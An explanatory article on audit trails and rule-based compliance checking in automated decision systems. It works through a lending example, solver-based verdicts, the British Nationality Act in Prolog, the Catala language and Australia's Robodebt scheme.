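# Audit trails and policy-compliance checking with symbolic rules in automated decision systems

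## Rules, decisions and the records an auditor reads

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people or their affairs. Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and hospitals run such systems, and their decisions usually have to follow a policy, meaning a statute, regulation or internal rule written in ordinary language. An auditor has to determine, months later, whether a particular decision complied. This is hard when the policy is a text document, the decision is a line in a database, and nobody recorded the steps in between.

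One remedy is symbolic representation, which means writing the rules, facts and decisions in a formal language with fixed meaning so that a program can reason over them. A policy written in such a language is called an encoded rule, and translating the policy into that language is called formalization. People used to do this by hand and now sometimes give it to a language model, a program that generates text. When the rule and the decision are both in this form, a program can retrace the decision and compare it with the rule. The comparison's usefulness depends on what was recorded, and a small invented example illustrates most of the difficulties.

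### A lender with three rules

Suppose a lender has the following policy.

- R1: refuse a loan when monthly debt exceeds 40% of monthly income.
- R2: as an exception to R1, refer the case to an officer when collateral covers the loan.
- R3: an officer must approve a refusal before the lender sends it.

A programmer might encode it like this:

```
R1: IF debt > 0.40 × income AND NOT covered THEN outcome = refuse
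R2: IF debt > 0.40 × income AND covered     THEN outcome = refer
R3: IF outcome = refuse AND notice_sent
    THEN approved AND approval_time < notice_time
```

The exception is now part of R1's condition, as "AND NOT covered". This is easy with one exception but becomes a serious problem in statutes, where exceptions have exceptions of their own.

An applicant earns 3,000 a month, owes 1,350 a month and offers no collateral. Forty per cent of 3,000 is 1,200, and 1,350 is more than that (it is 45% of income). No collateral covers the loan, so R2 does not apply, and R1 yields a refusal. This chain of encoded rules and facts, from which the decision follows, is the derivation. An officer approves the refusal at 14:02 and the notice goes out at 14:05. The lender then stores a decision record, which holds what it keeps about this one decision:

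| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | income 3,000; debt 1,350; collateral none |
| Rule version | lending rules, version 1 |
| Derivation | 1,350 > 1,200; not covered; therefore R1 |
| Outcome | refuse |
| Approval | loan officer, 14:02 |
| Notice sent | 14:05 |

A compliance check mechanically compares a decision, a record or a statement with encoded rules and returns a verdict. Here the program recomputes the 1,200 and confirms that R1 leads to the recorded outcome and that 14:02 comes before 14:05, so the verdict is "comply". If the officer had approved at 14:09, the verdict on R3 would be "violate".

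### A missing approval and a false income

Without the approval line, the check of R1 comes out as before, but R3 has no answer. The officer may have approved the refusal without anyone storing the approval, or no officer may have seen the case. The verdict is "undecidable", meaning that the available record lacks a fact the check needs (computability theory uses the word differently). Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the same three outcomes in *Auditable Agents* and prove that if a rule needs a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable however many other events the log holds. They admit that the result is not deep, but it means that a lender whose database has no column for approvals cannot show compliance with R3 for any refusal it has sent.

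In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) counts a missing entry as a violation when the record that should contain it is complete for the period. If the lender can show that its approval system recorded every approval that afternoon, and this one is missing, the verdict on R3 changes to "violate".

Software detects a missing field more readily than an empty one. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) seeded single defects into three synthetic decision records, producing 164 faulty variants. He then ran a schema check, which tests whether the prescribed fields are present and of the right type. The check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required property and accepted the other 113, including every one with an emptied field. Brandes chose the defects himself, so the proportion can't be generalized to real records. But he also found a real example in a public EU database of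 platforms' content restrictions, where one statement's required field for the facts contained the word "VIDE", French for "empty".

If the approval is restored but the applicant earns 3,600 and someone typed 3,000, debt is actually 37.5% of income, and R1 gives no ground for refusal. The stored record is identical to the accurate one in the table, so every check returns the same result as before and the record complies, even though the decision is wrong. A more sophisticated check would not help because, as Brandes argues, any procedure that reads only the record must treat true and false records of the same form alike. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a payslip or a second record from a party that the lender does not control.

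In the reverse case, the record is truthful but the decision is wrong. Catching such errors is the main thing encoded rules add to careful record-keeping. Suppose a record shows income of 3,000, debt of 1,100 and the outcome "refuse". It has all its fields and would pass a generic check for structure and consistency. A check that contains R1 catches the error because the debt is below the 1,200 limit.

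### What a solver does

Comparing 1,350 with 1,200 takes no special tool, but checking a policy with hundreds of interlocking conditions takes a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The set is satisfiable if some choice of values for the unknowns makes every statement true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the technique, describes a common design in which one component searches for a combination of true and false values that fits the logic, and another tests whether the arithmetic permits it.

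As Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* explains for the solver Z3, a statement always holds exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so a solver can prove the statement by showing that its negation cannot be true. An auditor can therefore check whether the lender's record can be true together with R3, and whether it can be true together with the opposite of R3, which is a refusal sent without prior approval.

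| Approval field | Record with R3 | Record with the opposite of R3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | comply |
| 14:09 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | violate |
| deleted | satisfiable | satisfiable | undecidable |

In the last row, the solver can fill the gap with either 14:02 or 14:09, since both values fit the rest of the record. Both questions are therefore satisfiable, and the verdict is undecidable because the record is incomplete. (If both were unsatisfiable, the record would contradict itself.) An undecidable verdict differs from Z3's "unknown" result, which Microsoft's *Basic Commands* reserves for formulas that the solver fails to settle and which reflects a limit of the tool.

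### Event logs and audit trails

The lender's computers also keep an ordinary event log, which records that someone opened a file at 14:01, an officer clicked a button at 14:02, and the mail server accepted a message at 14:05. The entry for the click does not show what the officer approved, or under which version of the rules. The US standards agency NIST defines an *audit log* in its glossary as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events that led to an operation. For automated decisions, an audit trail is an ordered collection of decision records and related events.

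*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a bank's chat assistant recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. The bank wants to know which model version was live, with which settings, and who had authorized them. This information may exist in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, but not as a single timeline. The paper proposes keeping approvals and waivers in the same tamper-evident record as the technical events.

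*Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer for AI agents and compares its decision records with the log of a conventional checker, which admits or rejects one request at a time. The paper lists six questions an auditor might ask and finds that all six can be answered from the records, but only two from the log. The comparison is a little uneven, since two of the questions concern alternatives that such a checker never receives. The paper also claims that an auditor can verify a decision without access to the policies. This check confirms that the system took the highest-ranked option among those marked as permitted, but not that the options were marked correctly.

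Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records settle a given claim. A firm could therefore log a great deal and still have no evidence of whether it followed a rule like R3.

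### Before, during and after the decision

Some checks don't require an applicant. Before the lender switches its system on, it can use a solver to check whether any combination of income, debt and collateral triggers both R1 and R2. No combination does so in the encoding above. If the programmer had forgotten "AND NOT covered", the solver would have produced a counterexample, such as an applicant with income 3,000, debt 1,350 and ample collateral, whom the lender would have to both refuse and refer. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of proof with testing, which covers only a finite number of samples.

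An officer can still skip the approval, whatever has been proved about R1 and R2. *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* (2022), a study of Australian banks, assigns requirements of this kind to checks at run time, giving deadlines and the separation of duties between staff as examples. For R3, the software would hold the notice until it finds an approval. The delay need not be long. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a filter that inspects an AI agent's actions before they take effect.

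Checks after the fact can use only what the system stored. Auditors traditionally drew a sample and read it by hand, whereas software can check every case. Regorous, the compliance tool in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), replays each logged case with the same algorithm it applies to a process design. Some policies can only be checked at this stage. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) mentions a rule that an external advisor should audit 20% of all cases, which no single decision can satisfy or break. Late checks cannot recover a field that nobody captured. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) defines auditing as a technique for complete event logs, but hospital logs, for example, are often incomplete.

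### What makes the decision

In the lender example, the encoded rules make the decision directly. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) describes the same arrangement for sorting genetic variants. For each variant, the software stores which rules it evaluated, the values involved, whether each condition held, and which rule finally fired, so the derivation is a trace of the computation.

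Many lenders would instead train a statistical model on past loans and combine it with rules. The model might return a risk score of 0.31, and an encoded rule refuses any loan above 0.25. The derivation then starts at the score. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) presents a compiler that automatically writes such traces, including the scores, the thresholds and the branch taken. It notes that the trace validates the decision but not the accuracy of the signal. A refused applicant will mostly want to know how the model arrived at 0.31, but a learned score has no derivation of this kind.

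The third arrangement uses a language-model agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as querying a database or sending an email. The agent reads the application, looks up the debts, writes the refusal and sends it. No encoded rule produces any of these steps. R1 and R3 are used only to block an action just before it happens or to check the record of it later. If the agent itself wrote the entry "officer approved", the result of the R3 check depends on evidence from the system being audited.

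### Four links that can break

Four links connect the text of a policy to an auditor's conclusion, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Each of the eight cases below examines one or more of these links.

An encoded rule can differ from the policy it is meant to implement. If the programmer had typed "≥" instead of ">", the lender would refuse an applicant who owes exactly 1,200, against its own policy, but every record would still comply with the encoded rule. Words cause more trouble than symbols. For example, a policy may require collateral to "cover" a loan without specifying whether to value it at its market price or at what a forced sale would bring. A term whose application needs human judgment is called open-textured, and a programmer has to fix its meaning in advance or leave the question to a person.

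When someone enters an income of 3,600 as 3,000, the recorded facts are wrong. Even when the facts are right, the record can misstate how the decision was made. The software may apply one version of the rules and store the version number of another, or an officer may fill in the approval a week later. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which one account described records being changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. This protects integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. It doesn't ensure completeness, which means that every relevant event is in the record, because leaving out an event doesn't break the chain.

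The last link is from the record to the auditor. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms in the EU database of content restrictions, using a language model to grade them and checking the grades himself. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. The lender's auditor would have the same problem if a file contained the outcome and the times but not the inputs. The auditor could see the refusal and its approval three minutes earlier, but could not redo the division that led to the refusal.

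## Statutes written as programs: nationality and tax law

An auditor can redo a decision only if the rule behind it is written down in enough detail. Some statutes are already nearly detailed enough. Provisions on citizenship or taxable gains can depend almost entirely on dates, amounts and family relations, so a programmer can translate them into code nearly clause by clause. This practice is usually called rules as code, and it dates back at least to the early 1980s, when a group in London encoded most of a nationality law.

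### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. The Act suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting set of about 500 rules.

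They used the logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which a rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect on 1 January 1983. In simplified form, its encoded rule is:

```
X becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1)
  IF  X was born in the UK on date D
  AND D is 1 January 1983 or later
  AND a parent of X was, on date D, a citizen or settled in the UK
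```

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether someone is a citizen, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition using other rules, stored facts, a calculation or a question to the user. In the paper's sample session, the query is whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William. Peter's claim now depends on William's status, so the next questions are about William. He was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December 1982 and had the right of abode, which made him a British citizen when the Act took effect the next day. The program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

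The proof also serves as an explanation. When the program asks for the father's name, the user can type "why" to see the rules that make the question relevant. After the program answers, the user can type "how" to see the rule that produced the answer and the conditions the program established. One condition is that Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983. Typing "how 2" shows how the program derived it, and the user can continue down to the facts they entered. An auditor with a stored copy of the proof could retrace the whole decision.

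The answer includes the section number because section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2). The program therefore had to record when someone became a citizen and under which provision, not just that they were one. The team discovered this early on and rewrote its first rules.

### Negation, counterfactuals and discretion

Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. This rule, called negation as failure, handles most exceptions well. If nothing shows that an exception covers William, the program treats him as not covered. The rule is riskier in an audit because, in the lender example, a missing approval would count as "not approved" when the correct verdict is undecidable. *The Treatment*, a later paper on the same encoding, adds that the method also treats every "if" as "if and only if", whether or not anyone intended that.

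Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program looks for a qualifying parent, finds none, infers that there is none, and refuses citizenship to the child the provision is meant to protect. To repair this, the team treated the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies, and had the program ask the user about the parents' status. They did not consider this entirely satisfactory. They also noticed that if the parents are identified later and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion, and the Act has no provision for that.

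Counterfactual provisions took more work. One covers a person who would have become a citizen had he not died or renounced citizenship. The team had to work out which conditions the drafter meant to waive and then write a separate set of rules, for example for people who died before the Act took effect but otherwise qualified. This was tedious and added many rules, which the drafter had avoided by using the counterfactual wording.

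Discretion was easier to represent. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State to extend a twelve-month period to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the standard case and another with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to extend the period. For vague terms such as "good character", the program gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An auditor can see where a person's judgment entered the decision, but has to assess that judgment separately.

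Sergot and colleagues admit that there is no way to justify a program's rules as rigorously as the program derives conclusions from them, so they had to work by trial and error. For instance, a section near the end of the Act makes a man the "father" only of his legitimate children, and another allows a later marriage to legitimate a child, so every rule about parents needed a date. Once the encoding had hundreds of rules, how easily they could change it was "largely a matter of luck".

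### Catala and default logic

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language intended to make encodings of this kind easier to check and maintain. Catala code follows the order of the statute. A source file contains the full legal text, with the code for each paragraph directly beneath it, so programmers can find the code they need to review when the legislature amends a paragraph.

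Older systems offer no such help. France has processed income tax returns with a system designed in 1990, which has about 80,000 lines of code in a language used only there. *Catala* (2022), a French-language article about the project, gives an example from the tax authority's code of an expression that only the person who wrote it could match to the article of law it represents.

Statutes tend to put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Catala keeps this order by using default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception blocks it. Each value in a program has a base definition and a list of exceptions, which the paper writes as

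$$\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \mid c :- v \rangle$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions, $c$ is the condition of the general rule and $v$ is its value. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

| Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|
| none, and $c$ is true | the general value $v$ |
| none, and $c$ is false | no value |
| exactly one | the value of that exception |
| two or more | conflict error; the program stops |

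An exception can have exceptions of its own, so the definitions form a tree. In Catala, the programmer could write the lender's R1 as it appears in the policy, without "AND NOT covered", and mark R2 as an exception to it.

### Selling a home under section 121

The paper's main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. A lawyer who worked with the team considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. Its opening paragraphs have the following effects.

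- (a) excludes the gain from income if, during the five years before the sale, the seller owned the home and used it as a main residence for at least two years each.
- (b)(1) caps the excluded gain at $250,000.
- (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 on a joint return if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and (b)(3) bars neither.
- (b)(2)(B) covers other joint returns. The cap is the sum of what each spouse would get if unmarried, and each counts as owning the home while either did.
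- (b)(3) withdraws the exclusion if the seller already used it for another sale in the previous two years.

The cap then has a general definition and an exception, shown here in simplified notation:

```
(b)(1)                   gain_cap = $250,000
(b)(2)(A)  EXCEPTION     gain_cap = $500,000
                         IF joint return AND conditions of (A) hold
```

Suppose Anna sells her home at a gain of $320,000. In the five years before the sale, she owned it for 1,400 days and lived in it for 900. The table shows the derivation both if she is single and if she files jointly with Ben, who lived there for the same 900 days but never owned any of it.

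| Provision | Anna, single | Anna and Ben, joint return |
|---|---|---|
| (a), ownership | 1,400 ≥ 730 days: met | Anna meets it; one spouse is enough |
| (a), residence | 900 ≥ 730 days: met | both meet it |
| (b)(3) | no other excluded sale | none for either spouse |
| (b)(1) | cap $250,000 | general cap $250,000 |
| (b)(2)(A) | does not apply | applies: cap $500,000 |
| Excluded gain | $250,000 | $320,000 |
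| Taxable gain | $70,000 | $0 |

If Ben had lived there for only 400 days, paragraph (A) would not apply, because both spouses must meet the residence test. Under (B), Anna would add $250,000 to the cap and Ben nothing, so $70,000 would again be taxable. An auditor who disagrees with a result can find the line of the program that produced it and read the paragraph of the statute that the line came from.

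Catala's interpreter can produce a rougher version of this table. For each definition it uses, it logs the position in the code and in the statute. Catala's developers built the log to help with debugging and thought it could easily be extended into a legal explanation for citizens. To serve as a decision record, the log would also have to be stored with the inputs and the version of the rules.

If the programmer forgets to mark (b)(2)(A) as an exception, two definitions of the cap apply to Anna and Ben's return. The program detects this conflict, stops, and displays the location of both definitions. The same would happen if their home were in a disaster area and Congress had added a $300,000 cap for such homes without settling how it relates to (A). The paper treats a conflict as either a programming error or a flaw in the law. Stopping is safer than silently choosing one of the two amounts,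 but the program detects a conflict only when it processes a case with that combination of facts.

### Testing the encoding

The 2021 paper encoded section 121 only up to (b)(4), about 15% of the section, in four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. It also encoded the whole French family benefits calculation, which is governed by 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The family benefits encoding took about 1,500 lines, including the legal text.

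The compiler step that translates exceptions into ordinary code was verified with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language. More importantly, it concerns only whether the computer executes the encoded rules as written, so someone still has to compare those rules with the law.

To find out whether lawyers could do this, Merigoux and colleagues recruited 18 law students from a master's programme in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. The students heard a 30-minute presentation on the project and a 15-minute introduction to section 121. They then read the code for ten minutes and answered five questions, including whether they could link the code to the meaning of the law. After discussing the code with the researchers for 15 minutes, they answered the same questions again. They gave considerably more positive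 answers the second time, but the researchers classified the free-text answers themselves and acknowledge that the study lacks scientific rigour.

They had also planted a bug in the code by replacing a "≤" with a "≥". The last question asked whether the student could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. In the second round seven said yes, including two who had spotted the bug. It is unclear why those two still said yes. The researchers find this result very encouraging after a two-hour crash course. But five students were prepared to certify the program without having spotted the reversed comparison, so an auditor shouldn't treat a lawyer's reading as sufficient.

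Another way to find errors is differential testing, which means running the same cases through the encoding and the system in use and examining every difference. The team compared its family benefits program with the official online simulator and found no differences. However, the simulator had no option for children in the care of social services, so the team also read its source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca. The code omitted article L755-12, which exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca fixed the error after the team reported it.

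The comparison of results had therefore missed an error that a suitable test household would have exposed. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2025) addresses this by generating test cases automatically. The tool produced hundreds of thousands of cases covering all branches of the Catala programs for French housing benefits and section 132 of the US tax code. Such cases should also reveal many conflicts between exceptions before a real claimant encounters one. Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error, since both sets of programmers may have misread the same article.

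### Use in France, and code written by language models

French authorities have tried Catala, but there is little sign that they rely on it yet. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits agency CNAF and one with the tax authority DGFiP. DGFiP also has an online repository for a Catala version of the income tax, with labels for items that still need legal research, implementation or a paired programming session.

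Translating statutes into code takes a lot of labour. Merigoux (2022) reports that encoding the housing benefits, which are set out in 106 pages of legal text, required 7,000 lines of code, 50 hours of work by a lawyer and programmer together, and another 120 hours of legal research and programming. Legislatures also keep amending the text, so the code has to be updated.

Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They paired French legal provisions with the Catala code people had written for them, and held back 89 pairs for testing. GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid code for 2.2% of the provisions without examples and 88.8% with 16 examples in the prompt. The best smaller models, after training on the other pairs, reached 93.3%.

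Code can be syntactically valid and still calculate the wrong benefit. The study measured how closely the output resembled the human version, but did not run unit tests to check the calculated amounts. In one example, the model correctly encoded an increase of 323 euros per additional dependant and its start date, but invented an end date that was not in the text it was given. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they would also need a source for that date. Code with a wrong date can run normally and produce a complete derivation for every claimant. In an earlier test, *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), better prompts similarly made more programs compile, but reasoning about the tax code remained difficult. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest using such models to assist the lawyer and programmer, and do not claim that the code can be used as it is.

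*Machina Pauliana* (2026) encodes a Dutch insolvency rule by hand in Catala and uses a language model only to determine the inputs. This keeps the model's errors out of the encoded rule, but the auditor has to check the inputs the model supplied.

### Fixing one interpretation

A program has to follow one reading of a legal text, even though the text can often be read in several ways. The objection to rules as code is that the programmer's choice then applies to everyone, without a court or legislature having made it. As a small example, the nationality program dates an abandoned infant's citizenship from the day someone finds the child, although section 1(2) is more naturally read as giving citizenship from birth. The team knew this and chose the date of discovery because the date of birth may be unknown.

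Supporters reply that administrative software already makes such choices. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux describes the decisions of these programs as interpretations of the law. Mélès's *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit* cites Sarah Lawsky, the legal scholar whose work on the logic of statutes inspired Catala, for the view that tax law has been formalized for years and the open question is how to do it. This argument is convincing for taxes and benefits that computers already calculate, but weaker for encoding provisions that officials still apply case by case.

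It also matters who makes the choice. In the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without returning to the statute. According to interviews at one agency, the specification was often ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. When a lawyer and a programmer draft together, questions come up while both have the statute in front of them. For section 121, they had to decide how many days "2 years" means (730, following a tax regulation) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not). DGFiP's repository has separate labels for items that require legal interpretation and items the agency hasn't validated, so at least some open choices are visible.

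Paired drafting shows the two drafters where they are choosing between readings of the law, but a later auditor sees only the reading they adopted unless they also recorded the alternative. A second, independent encoding can help recover it. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares formalizations of the same law by the decisions they produce, and a lawyer can then rule on a specific case where two of them disagree. The paper also cites a project in which language models encoded EU data protection law, where most failures came from choices about what to represent and fewer from faulty logic. If both encodings share an unlawful reading, comparing them will not reveal it, and the auditor has to go back to the statute and the courts.

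## Australia's Robodebt scheme: a rule applied consistently and unlawfully

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim more than a billion dollars from people who had received welfare benefits. The software mostly followed its encoded rule, but the rule estimated income in a way that the Social Security Act 1991 did not allow. A compliance check against that rule would therefore have approved debts that people did not owe.

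### How the software calculated a debt

Under the Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earn in each fortnight. For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services was already comparing the earnings that recipients declared with the annual figures that employers reported to the tax office. According to the later Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers in those years reviewed about 20,000 files annually, choosing those where overpayment seemed most likely. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment details.

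Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. For a full tax year, this meant dividing by 26. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the person as overpaid. It could also add a 10% penalty. The department recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through repayment plans and debt collectors. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years.

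Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use artificial intelligence, but its advisers at Data61, a national data science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the eventual software as "a system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions.

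### Three people with the same tax record

Suppose someone earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they receive benefits and truthfully declare no income. Their employer reports $13,000 for the year. Assume that the first $150 of fortnightly income, the free area, doesn't affect the benefit, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The derivation is:

```
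averaged fortnightly income     13,000 / 26  =   500
income above the free area      500 − 150    =   350
overpayment per fortnight       350 × 0.50   =   175
13 benefit fortnights           175 × 13     = 2,275
```

The arithmetic is correct, but the person owes nothing. With the penalty, the demand would be $2,502.50.

Now consider two other people who received benefits in the same 13 fortnights and also declared no income. Both earned $13,000 from the same kind of employer, but at different times. (The last row assumes a benefit of at least $425 a fortnight.)

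| Actual earnings | Actual overpayment | Robodebt's claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 in each fortnight without benefits | $0 | $2,275 |
| $500 in every fortnight | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| $1,000 in each fortnight with benefits | $5,525 | $2,275 |

The claim is right only for the second person. All three have the same annual income, benefit dates and declarations on file, so no check of those entries could distinguish them. A solver would find the record compatible with both a debt of zero and a debt of $5,525, so the correct verdict is "undecidable", as in the lender example with the deleted approval. Robodebt replaced the missing fortnightly earnings with an average and treated the average as a recorded fact.

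More precise dates would sometimes have prevented the error. If the employer had reported that the first person's job lasted only for the 13 fortnights without benefits, the software could have averaged the income over those fortnights and assigned none to the others. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the tax year. Even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied during the job. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, notes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

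To charge the penalty lawfully, the department needed evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have assumed that a debt calculated by averaging proved this failure. For the first person in the table, the department would thus have calculated a debt from an invented income, then inferred a breach of the reporting rules from that debt.

### Legal warnings, court orders and settlements

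The problem was known before the scheme began. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea. They stressed that the Act required the use of actual fortnightly income and were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with it, according to an overview in Tasmanian Times. Policy advice from the same time was that averaging did not comply with the legislation and could produce the wrong debt. According to LSJ, a legal journal, the department repeatedly raised the need for legislative change in January and February 2015.

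A memo to ministers in February 2015 still said that new legislation would be needed. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that it would not, and no longer mentioned averaging. It also falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The full online version started in September 2016 and soon drew public criticism. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with legislative requirements, and it resumed. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of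 averaging did not comply with the law.

In November 2019, the Federal Court declared a debt demand against Deanna Amato, a former student, invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the debt. The government had consented to the court's orders, so the court did not have to resolve a dispute about the whole scheme. But the reasoning applied to anyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, and the government stopped raising debts on that basis the same month.

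The scheme raised a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. Not all of the money was collected. The 2020 class action settlement covered more than $720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, $400 million in unlawful demands and $112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The article also reports that the Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

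The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, and evidence from its inquiry led the claimants to reopen the class action. The government agreed to pay a further $475 million, which a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the firm that financed the case was appealing over its share of the second settlement. The government also plans to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, which would affect about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

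### What an audit could have established

An auditor could have asked four questions about these debts, but could have used the decision records to answer at most the first and part of the last.

| Question | What the decision records could show | What else the auditor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software apply its rule? | whether the debt followed from the stored inputs | the original tax data and declarations |
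| Did the rule match the Act? | that the software used averaging | the text of the Act and legal advice |
| Was averaged income evidence of fortnightly income? | nothing about the actual fortnights | payslips, bank records or employer details |
| Who had to prove what? | whether the recipient replied | the law on the burden of proof |

For most debts, the answer to the first question was probably yes. In a paper on the system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman described its decisions as accurate on the information the department had at the time, which was the tax data. That finding concerns the calculation, and the paper also identifies a change in the quality of information the department was prepared to act on. However, the Royal Commission found that the early online system sometimes deleted declared income, duplicated earnings when it failed to match employers' names, and mishandled certain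 allowances. An auditor who recomputed a debt from the stored inputs would have missed a duplicated salary, because those inputs already included the duplicate.

An auditor could answer the second question without any individual's file, by comparing the instruction to average income with the Act's requirement to use actual fortnightly income. The conflict lay in the income figure that the software put into the formula for reducing the benefit, so the formula itself could match the Act's exactly. Catala's paired drafting might have exposed the conflict, but the department's lawyers had already identified it.

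An annual income total can sometimes show that a declaration was incomplete, depending on facts outside the record, but it does not determine the debt. If someone received benefits in all 26 fortnights, declared no earnings, and had an employer who correctly reported $3,900, they must have left out some earnings. If they earned $150 in each fortnight, they would owe nothing under the assumptions above. If they earned $650 in each of six fortnights and nothing in the others, they would owe $1,500, but averaging would show no debt. The annual total was a good reason to investigate, which is how the department had previously used it.

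The files partly show how the burden of proof fell on recipients. The appendices to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* include a standard debt letter for cases with "no customer contact", so the department distinguished at least some debts raised when recipients had not responded. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others may have moved, overlooked the letter or failed to understand it. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. People who logged on could also incur a debt by confirming a correct annual figure, because nobody warned them that the software would average it.

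A record that someone didn't respond doesn't justify treating their silence as proof. A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate inquiry, objected that the process made clients "prove their innocence". The research centre Allens Hub (2023) argued in its submission to the Royal Commission that the administrative decision-maker should bear the burden of proof. Robodebt's treatment of silence resembles negation as failure, but the consequences were worse than in the nationality program because a missing answer became grounds for demanding money.

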